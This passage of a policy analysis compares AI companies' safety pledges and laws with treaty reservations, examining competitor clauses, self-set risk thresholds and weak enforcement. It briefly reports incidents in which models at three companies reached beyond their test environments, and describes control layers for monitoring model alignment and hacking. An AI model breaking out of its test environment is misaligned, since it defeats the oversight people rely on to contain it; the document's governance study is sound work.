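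The White House's public announcement left out most of these limits. It described a promise to test AI systems for security before release, partly with independent experts, but did not mention that the detailed promise covered only some models. Anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought the pledge broader than it was.

In the September text, companies also say that they mean to keep the commitments only until regulation on "substantially the same issues" takes effect. This fitted the administration's description of the commitments as a bridge to government action. But the provision does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a European law or a state law such as California's Senate Bill 53 had ended its commitments even where that law does not apply. The better reading is that a commitment ends only where a law replaces it, since otherwise commitments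 would lapse in some places before any regulation took over there.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies that adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024 made a stricter promise than companies did in 2023. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds, and this promise has no competitor clause.

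But each company sets the thresholds itself. It must define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose that point and give examples. It should take advice from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them can veto its choice.

Because each company sets its own thresholds, two companies with identical models can have different obligations under the same pledge. Suppose one sets its threshold at helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the other at helping an expert design a new one. If both models can do the first but not the second, only the first company must add safeguards or hold its model back. A company may also account for "other relevant risk factors" in its thresholds. It could use this provision to compare its model with rivals' models and so consider marginal risk, which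 the pledge does not mention.

The exception for sensitive information applies to the promise of public transparency. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". For commercial secrets, the company itself must weigh its loss against the public's gain, and outsiders can't check its judgment without seeing the information. Under the pledge, companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, which partly makes up for this, but they need to do so only "as appropriate".

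The broadest exception is a short passage near the start of the text. Because the science is still developing, the companies' "approaches" to the pledge's three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The outcomes are general: companies manage risks effectively, are accountable for doing so and are transparent to outsiders. All eight detailed paragraphs count as approaches, including the one that contains the promise not to develop or deploy. Read literally, the passage would let a company drop that promise and still keep to the pledge, as long as it publicly explained why.

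Treaty law's object and purpose test, if applied here, counts against this literal reading. The promise to hold back models whose risks are intolerable is essential to the pledge, and an exception that removed it would leave mostly a duty to publish explanations. A narrower reading avoids this problem because companies could change how they test models and set thresholds but would still have to act on the results. No court or treaty body exists to choose between the two readings, so in practice each company chooses for itself.

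### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), so the Accord is not limited to systems that surpass humans.

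The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It describes four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish, which Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
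2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord has fewer explicit exceptions than the pledges of 2023 and 2024. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to unreleased models, and it does not exclude models weaker than a company's best. The duty to stop models from hacking has no qualifier except the word "should". It followed a series of incidents at three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached beyond their test environments.

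The Accord is limited by how little it specifies. Mascellino, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describe no capability threshold, no deadline, no test of an auditor's independence and no duty to publish the audit's findings. They also describe no duty to delay or withdraw a model that fails an audit. A company may have to fix a problem, but it can apparently keep the model in service while it does so.

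The third layer is also weak because the company designs the controls, and the auditor assesses whether they work. If one company monitors its models for twenty dangerous abilities and another for three, both can pass if their systems work as designed, and the second company has the easier audit. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and a common standard for the controls would close this gap.

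It is unclear how firmly the signatories promised to establish the four layers. Deutscher calls them recommendations and says the companies had already put several into practice. Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not governments later write them into law. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The participants also disagreed about how much they had settled. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a start. Basu contrasts this with the response of David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, who treated the Accord as "mission accomplished", in Basu's words.

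The Accord commits companies to less than Amodei himself has proposed. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and he wrote in November that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". Yet a company could satisfy the third layer, as Mascellino describes it, with an auditor who sees far less. Amodei also wants legislation to limit how fast AI systems improve their successors and to control the pace of the most advanced development, but neither idea is among the Accord's four layers.

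The terms may be light partly because the companies helped write them. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the pact came out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg. Parties to a treaty also negotiate its terms, but they usually want something from one another, so they have reason to resist each other's exceptions. In the Accord, each company promised mainly to control itself. If six rivals can all accept a text within days, it is likely to require what most of them already do.

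All six signatories are based in the United States. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both joined the 2023 commitments and publish safety frameworks.

### The EU code of practice and xAI's partial signature

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight than the company pledges, although signing it is voluntary. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must show it some other way.

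The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The safety chapter contains exceptions similar to those in company frameworks. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. This exception is narrower than a company's usual right to redact, because the Commission's AI Office can see the full framework.

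Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the Accord, which is much shorter and vaguer. Both texts deal with the control of advanced models, but the code adds specific duties and is backed by a regulator.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright part overreach. The Commission listed xAI as a signatory of that one chapter and noted that the company would have to show by other means that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

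xAI's partial signature is the closest AI counterpart to a reservation. Others had drafted the common text, and xAI decided on its own, when it joined, which provisions to leave out. Anyone can compare its signature with the full code and see exactly what it excluded, which is impossible with a company's own framework.

xAI's partial signature differs from a treaty reservation in two ways. A valid reservation removes or changes a legal duty, whereas xAI's signature left its duties under the AI Act in place and changed only how it must prove that it meets them. The code also gave other signatories, such as Google and OpenAI, no right to object to xAI's choice or to refuse to treat it as a signatory.

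A treaty lawyer might also treat xAI's choice to sign only one chapter as partial consent rather than a reservation. Article 17 of the Vienna Convention lets a state consent to only part of a treaty if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Some treaties let each state choose which parts to accept, and such a choice is not a reservation. The code seems to work this way, since the Commission accepted a signature to one chapter. If so, findings about reservations apply to xAI's choice only if states make reservations and choose parts for the same reasons, chiefly that they find the excluded provisions burdensome. xAI's stated reasons fit that pattern, but they come from one company on one occasion.

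The table below shows which pledges eight large American companies have joined. The column for the code gives each company's position as of August 2025, when the Commission published its list of signatories.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
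| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |

All eight companies joined the Seoul commitments, under which each sets its own thresholds. The code has the most detailed duties of the four pledges, and it is the only one that one company openly refused to sign and another signed only in part.

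### A treaty that allows only one reservation

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. It is the most binding of these instruments, and it bans almost all reservations. Article 34 allows federal states to adapt their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional government, but adds that "[n]o other reservation may be made in respect of this Convention."

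Counting reservations would therefore make the treaty look almost free of exceptions. But Article 3, which defines its scope, already contains several large ones:

- **National defence.** The treaty does not cover matters relating to national defence at all.
- **National security.** A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". It must still conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions.
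- **Research.** The treaty does not generally cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies.** A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it may either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

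The first three exceptions are restrictive clauses, which every party can rely on. The fourth works more like a reservation. Each state must declare, when it signs or ratifies, which of the two methods it will use for private companies, and the choice affects only that state. A state can amend its declaration at any time. This gives it more freedom than an ordinary reservation would, since those are hard to widen after joining.

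Whatever a state chooses, it must address the risks from private companies in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and it may not use the choice to reduce its existing human rights obligations. The drafters in effect wrote the object and purpose test into the exception. But they left "other appropriate measures" undefined, so two states could regulate the same AI company very differently and both comply.

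Drafters of other treaties have also banned reservations but written exceptions into the text. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, prohibits all reservations. But Article 124 let a state, on joining, refuse the Court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France and Colombia used this provision.

Exceptions written into a treaty probably make it easier for governments to accept a ban on reservations. Their advantage over reservations is that the parties negotiate the limits together, as they did when they tied the national security exception to international law. But every party can use the exceptions, including those that would have joined without them. If the drafters of an AI pledge prohibited partial signatures like xAI's, companies that wanted the same freedom could press for vaguer wording in the shared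 text. The prohibition would make the pledge firmer only if the drafters could resist that pressure without losing the companies whose models matter most.

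## Who files reservations, and which AI companies write exceptions?

About 30 percent of 2,207 human rights treaty ratifications by 199 states included a reservation. Researchers have two rival explanations. In the first, a state enters reservations because it takes the treaty seriously. Its government compares the text with domestic law before joining and excludes the few provisions it cannot or will not carry out, so that it does not break them later. In the second, a state enters reservations because it wants the standing of a party without the duties that would constrain it.

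The same two accounts can explain why an AI company writes an exception into its safety framework. If the first is right, an exception is a mildly good sign about the rest of the document, because the company has thought about which promises it can keep, but if the second is right, an exception is a warning.

### What the two accounts predict about states

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested the accounts by comparing how many reservations, understandings and declarations, not just reservations, states made to six core human rights treaties. If states make them because they take human rights seriously, liberal democracies should make more than other states. If states make them to escape their obligations, liberal democracies should make fewer, perhaps after allowing for differences among the democracies themselves. Liberal democracies made more, and Neumayer concluded that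 the results strongly fit the first account.

Suppose a treaty has twenty provisions. State A already complies with eighteen and intends to keep every promise it makes, so it files reservations to the other two. State B complies with only five and has no plans to change, but it files no reservations. State B looks more committed as a result, although State A will comply with far more of the treaty.

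But Neumayer's result also fits a version of the second account. Democracies tend to have courts that might enforce a treaty, which gives their governments more reason to avoid its obligations. Hill (2016) argues in *Avoiding Obligation* that states file reservations where an obligation would have real consequences. Counting reservations by type of government can't show whether a state filed them because it is conscientious or because it expects to lose in court.

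*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* takes the less charitable view. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (2012) interprets the number of reservations as a sign that "at least some states are not serious about their human rights obligations". Its evidence is a comparison of international agreements by subject:

| Subject | No reservations | One to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 99% | 1% | 0% |
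| Environment | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Security | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| Human rights | 68% | 20% | 12% |

Differences this large would almost never arise by chance. They show that reservations cluster in human rights agreements, but not which states make them, so they cannot establish why states make them either.

One likely reason for the clustering is that a human rights reservation does little harm to other governments. When a state exempts itself from a tariff cut, its trading partners lose sales and have a reason to object, but an exemption from a rule on juvenile detention harms the state's own residents.

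Nearly all research on treaty reservations concerns human rights, which limits what we can learn from it about AI companies. A company's safeguards resemble human rights duties because they protect the public rather than other companies, but they also resemble trade concessions because a company that keeps them may fall behind rivals that don't. Findings about human rights reservations apply to AI exceptions only if the burden of keeping a promise drives both. They would not apply if companies write exceptions mainly to influence or respond to their rivals, since states rarely file human rights reservations for those reasons.

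### Demanding provisions attract more reservations

In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) studied provisions as well as states, coding reservations to the ten core human rights treaties paragraph by paragraph. They expected states to file more reservations to demanding provisions, those that create strong, precise obligations and require domestic action, because these are harder to comply with and force larger policy changes.

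The data supported this. Contrary to earlier studies, they also showed that government type and legal system did not fully explain which states file reservations. States appeared to weigh each obligation separately and adjust their commitments accordingly.

Data on individual treaty paragraphs allow a sharper comparison. When a state accepts one paragraph and excludes the next, the content of the paragraphs can explain the difference, but the state's type of government cannot by itself, because it is the same for every paragraph on the day the state joins.

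A government's position at home also affects which kind of reservation it chooses. Joining a treaty gives domestic actors new grounds to challenge the executive, and these challenges vary by state. An executive who expects lawsuits, for example, has most reason to exclude provisions that judges could apply directly. One who fears a dispute with the legislature might exclude a provision that would require new laws.

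The finding about demanding provisions is the most useful one for AI commitments, because applying it to companies doesn't require a corporate equivalent of democracy. But it doesn't show why a state excludes such a provision. A conscientious state does so to avoid breaking it, and an evasive state does so because only demanding provisions would constrain it.

Both accounts predict that AI companies will write exceptions to their most burdensome promises, but they differ on the quality of the rest of the framework. If companies write exceptions because they take their promises seriously, those that write them should have better frameworks than those that don't. If they write them to avoid obligations, their frameworks should be no better, and perhaps worse.

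### The six companies that refer to competitors

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments as not having published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other twelve companies' frameworks, plus one from Shanghai AI Lab, which did not join the commitments, make up the thirteen that Williams and colleagues counted in October 2025.

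Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. The other seven companies (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab and xAI) did not.

The count of six companies depends on a generous reading, and a strict count would give three. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind openly allowed themselves to adjust safeguards because of what others had done. Meta put the comparison with others into its definition of a dangerous model. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools, and Amazon's example was internet search, so it may not have had rivals' models in mind.

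No newer count of all the frameworks appears to exist. OpenAI's competitor clause was still in force in September 2026, and Anthropic replaced its own clause with commitments that also depend on competitors. Both companies therefore still belong on the list.

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, suggests that the practice has spread. Its reviewers said that "all the developers" take the position that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Taken literally, that would add xAI to the list as a seventh company, but the evidence is weak because the index's detailed criticism of competitor conditions mentions only Anthropic and OpenAI.

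The six companies are also exactly the six that the Frontier Model Forum named as its members when it reported that every member had a framework. There are 1,716 ways to pick six companies from thirteen, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it has several possible explanations. The members include the largest developers, which have the closest rivals to worry about. Members also discuss safety practices in the Forum and may have borrowed from one another.

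Anthropic adopted its broader clause in October 2024, and the other five companies published their references to competitors between February and April 2025, so they may have copied the idea. If they did, the six decisions are not six independent pieces of evidence about why companies write exceptions.

METR reviewed twelve of these frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. All six companies that refer to competitors set thresholds, as do G42, Magic and xAI, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not.

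| | Capability thresholds | No capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to competitors | 6 | 0 |
| Does not | 3 | 3 |

If the three frameworks without thresholds were scattered at random among the twelve companies, the chance that all three would fall outside the group of six is 6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10, or 1 in 11. The pattern fits the idea that companies attach exceptions to promises with some content, but with so few companies, chance could easily produce it.

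### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded areas within their expertise, and the Institute averaged the grades. Five of the companies had a safety framework. The other four (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI) had none and received D- or F for this part of the index.

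A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute gave the same five frameworks percentage scores in three 2025 publications. *Risk Identification* covers how a company finds risks, *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* covers how it sets limits and measures against them, and *Risk Governance* covers who makes and checks decisions.

| Company | Refers to competitors (October 2025) | Framework grade, 2026 | Identification, 2025 | Analysis, 2025 | Governance, 2025 |
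|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | 28% | 26% | 48% |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| Meta | Yes | C- | 33% | 36% | 15% |
| xAI | No | D | 5% | 31% | 23% |

In the 2026 grades, all four companies that refer to competitors rank above xAI, the one that does not. Converted to the index's 0-to-4.3 scale, their grades average about 2.2, compared with 1.0 for xAI. This is what the first account predicts. But the comparison group is a single company, and xAI would have a one-in-five chance of ranking last even if competitor references were unrelated to quality.

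In the 2025 scores, xAI did better than Google DeepMind and Meta on governance, and better than Anthropic on risk analysis. Its low average came mainly from its risk identification score.

The grades also partly depend on the exceptions themselves. The 2026 reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing its promise to pause with one conditional on competitors, and OpenAI for leaving room to adjust its requirements. These criticisms presumably lowered their grades, but both companies still received the highest ones, which makes the link between high grades and exceptions a little more credible. The length of the documents could bias the comparison in the other direction. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, and a long, detailed document also has more promises to which a company might attach an exception. Detail could therefore produce both the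 good grades and the exceptions, whether or not the company is sincere.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers more companies. It rated twelve frameworks and found independent oversight largely absent. On whether a company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk, Anthropic scored 75 percent, Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25 percent each, and the median was zero. Two of those four companies refer to competitors. Apart from Anthropic, the group of six does not stand out from the other companies on this one criterion.

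So the ratings slightly support the first account. They don't support the simple version of the second, in which companies with exceptions have the worst frameworks. But the ratings measure what companies wrote, and a company that wanted to avoid its obligations could also write a thorough framework.

### Why xAI had little need of an exception

xAI's framework had an unusually precise statement of how much risk the company would tolerate. In the 2025 scores it got 57 percent for setting a risk tolerance, while the other four companies got between 3 and 24 percent. It was the only one with any credit for expressing its tolerance as a full calculation, in which the probability of a harm is multiplied by its severity. Judged by precision alone, this was the most demanding promise in the group, and it came without a competitor clause.

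But a demanding provision must also require action, and xAI's framework was weak in this respect. xAI scored 10 percent on protocols for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, while Anthropic and Meta scored 75 percent and OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 50 percent. The Future of Life Institute compared frameworks in force in late 2025 and noted that xAI did not explicitly define how it decides whether to deploy a model. xAI argued that a model's expected benefits might justify deploying it even when a benchmark had revealed risks. The 2026 reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

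Suppose two companies each set a limit of one in a thousand on the chance that a model contributes to a certain disaster. The first promises to withhold any model above the limit unless a rival has already released a similar one. The second promises only to take the limit into account. If a model exceeds the limit and no rival has released a similar one, the first company must withhold it, but the second may release it. Yet the first company's commitment has one exception and the second's has none.

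xAI's sentence about expected benefits is itself an exception in the sense of a clause that limits what the company promises. It needs no rival to trigger it, and it could excuse almost any release. Counting competitor clauses alone therefore makes xAI's framework look firmer than it is.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, and often committed to "developing" safeguards without specifying them in advance. Such discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, according to the paper. But this vagueness also means that outsiders cannot tell beforehand what a company will do.

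AI companies have no common text, which complicates any comparison with treaties. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky could check every state against the same paragraphs. If the most evasive AI companies write undemanding promises instead of exceptions, the companies that do write exceptions will look better than they would if all of them had to start from the same wording.

### Do the exceptions fall on the costliest promises?

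Protecting a model from theft by a well-resourced state is among the most expensive safeguards, and two of the six companies make their exceptions there. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind can adjust its security levels because of weakly protected public models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic recommends a level of security against state-backed thieves for the industry but does not promise to reach that level alone.

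The written policies of the other four companies do not follow this pattern. OpenAI's clause applies to both cheap and expensive safeguards in all three capability areas the company tracks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparisons when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need protection, so a favourable comparison could exempt it from every safeguard. A broad clause might still matter only for expensive safeguards, since a company would gain little by dropping a cheap one, but the wording alone is not enough to establish this.

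Companies also don't give cost as their reason. Google DeepMind says certain safeguards are much less valuable to society if other developers do not adopt them. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 clause that lowering its safeguards after a rival's failure would add little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that no framework openly mentions competitive disadvantage, although safeguards take time and money. The two explanations overlap most for security, which is expensive and also of limited use if a thief can take an equivalent model from another company. Exceptions for security are therefore poor evidence for choosing between them. An exception for an expensive safeguard that works whether or not rivals adopt it would be better evidence that cost is the reason.

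The promise to stop developing or releasing a model probably fits that description best. A company that keeps it can lose its market position, and doing so at least prevents whatever harm that company's own model would have done. The *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, some by adding conditions about competitors. The leaders of the first three had recently spoken in favour of being able to slow or pause development. According to the index, every such proposal depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical terms that each could verify, and none of the companies offered to stop first.

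Four companies retreated on what is arguably their most demanding promise while keeping, and in places improving, less demanding ones such as publishing their frameworks and testing for dangerous abilities. This is the closest parallel in the AI evidence to the finding about demanding provisions. Difficulty is not the only possible reason, since Anthropic defended its own retreat by pointing to the effect a lone pause would have on the rest of the field.

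Anthropic's revisions suggest that exceptions grow as a promise becomes harder to keep. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four from September 2023 to May 2025 and five since February 2026. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. Nine months later it dropped its firm promise to pause, a much larger step than the exceptions it had added before. One company's history cannot prove that the growing difficulty caused the changes, since political conditions and Anthropic's view of its rivals were changing too.

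States normally have to make their reservations when they join a treaty, before they know exactly how burdensome compliance will be. AI companies can wait to write exceptions until a model is near a threshold and the burden is clear. If a growing burden leads to exceptions, some of the seven companies that did not mention competitors in October 2025 may not have had a model dangerous enough to make their promises burdensome.

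## Do exceptions multiply when a promise can be enforced?

A government that files a reservation risks objections from other states and questions from critics at home about why it wants to be excused. It has reason to take that risk only if someone could hold it to the provision and complying would force it to change something.

Let *p* be the chance that someone enforces a provision, *c* the burden of complying with it and *r* the burden of filing a reservation. Filing is worthwhile when *p* × *c* is greater than *r*. Suppose that for one government *c* is 100 and *r* is 5. If its courts have an even chance of enforcing the provision, the expected burden of joining without a reservation is 50, so it files one. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected burden is 1, so it doesn't file, although it dislikes the provision just as much.

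Hill tested this idea on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major UN human rights treaty. Hill measured how well each country's own law protected civil rights, political rights and physical safety, to show how far it fell short of the treaty. Governments were more likely to enter reservations when their legal standards were laxer than the covenant's (*c*) and when their judges were likely to enforce it (*p*). Hill also concluded that the institutions that enforce law at home better explain how states join such treaties than a broad division into democracies and autocracies does.

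If Hill is right, a ratification without reservations is a poor sign of commitment, because such ratifications are most likely where the treaty will change little. But the evidence comes from comparing countries on one treaty. Countries with strong courts also tend to have more government lawyers to spot conflicts between a treaty and domestic law, and that alone could produce more reservations.

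McKibben and Western (2018), in *‘Reserved Ratification’*, reached a similar conclusion using event history analysis, which models when events such as ratifications happen. They argue that leaders whose policies already violate a treaty can still ratify it because reservations prevent domestic challenges.

Findings on legal systems support the idea less clearly. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky found that common law countries, such as Britain and its former colonies, are more likely to file reservations than civil law countries. This may be because a common law ruling sets a precedent, so losing one case can bind a government in many later ones. Countries with Islamic law also file more reservations, but often because a treaty conflicts with religious law, regardless of what their courts might do.

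### The United States and the civil and political rights covenant

The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 with five reservations, five understandings and four declarations. The United States used the reservations where the covenant demanded more than American law did:

- It refused to restrict speech protected by the Constitution, although Article 20 requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred.
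- It kept the right to impose the death penalty, including for crimes committed by people under eighteen.
- It accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as the Constitution already prohibited such treatment.
- It declined to give offenders the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after their crime.
- It kept the right to treat juveniles as adults in exceptional circumstances.

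The reservation on cruel treatment meant the United States could comply without changing anything, because it limited the obligation to what American law already required. The reservation on the death penalty protected an existing practice, since some American states still executed people for crimes they had committed as minors until the Supreme Court ended this in 2005.

The first declaration provides that Articles 1 to 27, which contain all the covenant's rights, "are not self-executing", meaning that American judges cannot apply them without a further law from Congress. It is not a reservation in the treaty sense, because it leaves the country's duties to other states unchanged. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court relied on the declaration in finding that the covenant had not created obligations that federal courts could enforce.

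In a count of exceptions, this declaration would be one item among fourteen, but it affects every right in the covenant, while each reservation affects one or two provisions. In *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, its reply to the UN committee that monitors the covenant, the United States accepted that reservations should generally be "specific, transparent and subject to review". Its five reservations are at least specific, while the declaration is transparent but as broad as it could be.

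The government may have added the reservations because it did not trust the declaration to keep the covenant out of court. Chung (2016), in *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations*, describes officials who worried, long after 1992, that courts might not enforce such conditions and that the country would face liabilities it had never intended. But the government may also have wanted to avoid breaking its word to other states, even where no judge could punish it. The American case therefore fits Hill's argument, but it also fits the more charitable account, in which states file reservations because they take a treaty seriously. Goldsmith (2005), in *The Unexceptional U.S. Human Rights RUDs* (the initials stand for reservations, understandings and declarations), argues that the United States is not unusual in attaching such conditions.

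### Laws that enforce a company's own words

Until 2026, no American law specifically required an AI company to follow its safety framework. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

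The framework must cover a list of topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and manages risks from internal use. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish an update within 30 days and give its reasons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law therefore lets a company weaken a promise as long as it does so openly.

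Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Steptoe, another law firm, lists two examples of violations: failing to publish or update a framework, and failing to report a critical safety incident. Breaking one's own framework is also a violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting problems can sue on their own behalf.

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a violation may never come to light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So *p* × *c* is small if *c* counts only the fine. But a lawsuit could also hurt a company by exposing internal documents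 or alarming customers.

The legislature had earlier passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), that bill would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it and convened experts to plan an alternative. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the most demanding bills failing and modest ones that mirror what the industry already does becoming law. Companies have less reason to seek exceptions from a law of that kind, just as countries have less reason to make reservations to a treaty when their domestic law already meets its standards.

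Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits would make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, and detection is the weakest point of the California law.

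The European Union has the largest penalties. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching duties in the Act itself, so a company cannot avoid them by promising less.

SB 53 gives companies a different incentive from the one treaties give states, because each company writes the text that the Attorney General will enforce. Suppose a company plans to test its models for ten dangerous abilities but is sure of completing only six of the tests on time. It could promise ten with an exception for delays, or promise six and do the rest voluntarily. The second option is simpler and leaves no exception to criticise. If Hill's findings about states also apply to companies, enforcement should lead companies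 to promise less or move promises out of the enforceable text, and only sometimes to add exceptions. This is an inference, and it fails if companies regard the legal risk as too small to affect their drafting.

### Company texts before and after January 2026

Most of the competitor exceptions in safety frameworks are older than the law.

| Date | Law | Company text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Anthropic adopts its broader competitor clause |
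| February–April 2025 | | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI publish references to competitors |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor signs SB 53 | |
| 19 December 2025 | | Anthropic announces a separate compliance framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic drops its firm promise to pause |
| 28 May 2026 | | OpenAI publishes a separate legal framework |
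| 2 August 2026 | EU fines become possible | |

OpenAI made a large retreat in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. The new text allowed high-risk models with suitable safeguards and added the competitor clause. OpenAI presented the update as a tightening in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. No law then in force in California or New York could have punished the company for breaking either version. OpenAI might have been preparing for such a law, since SB 1047 had reached the governor's desk the year before and the EU had already adopted the AI Act.

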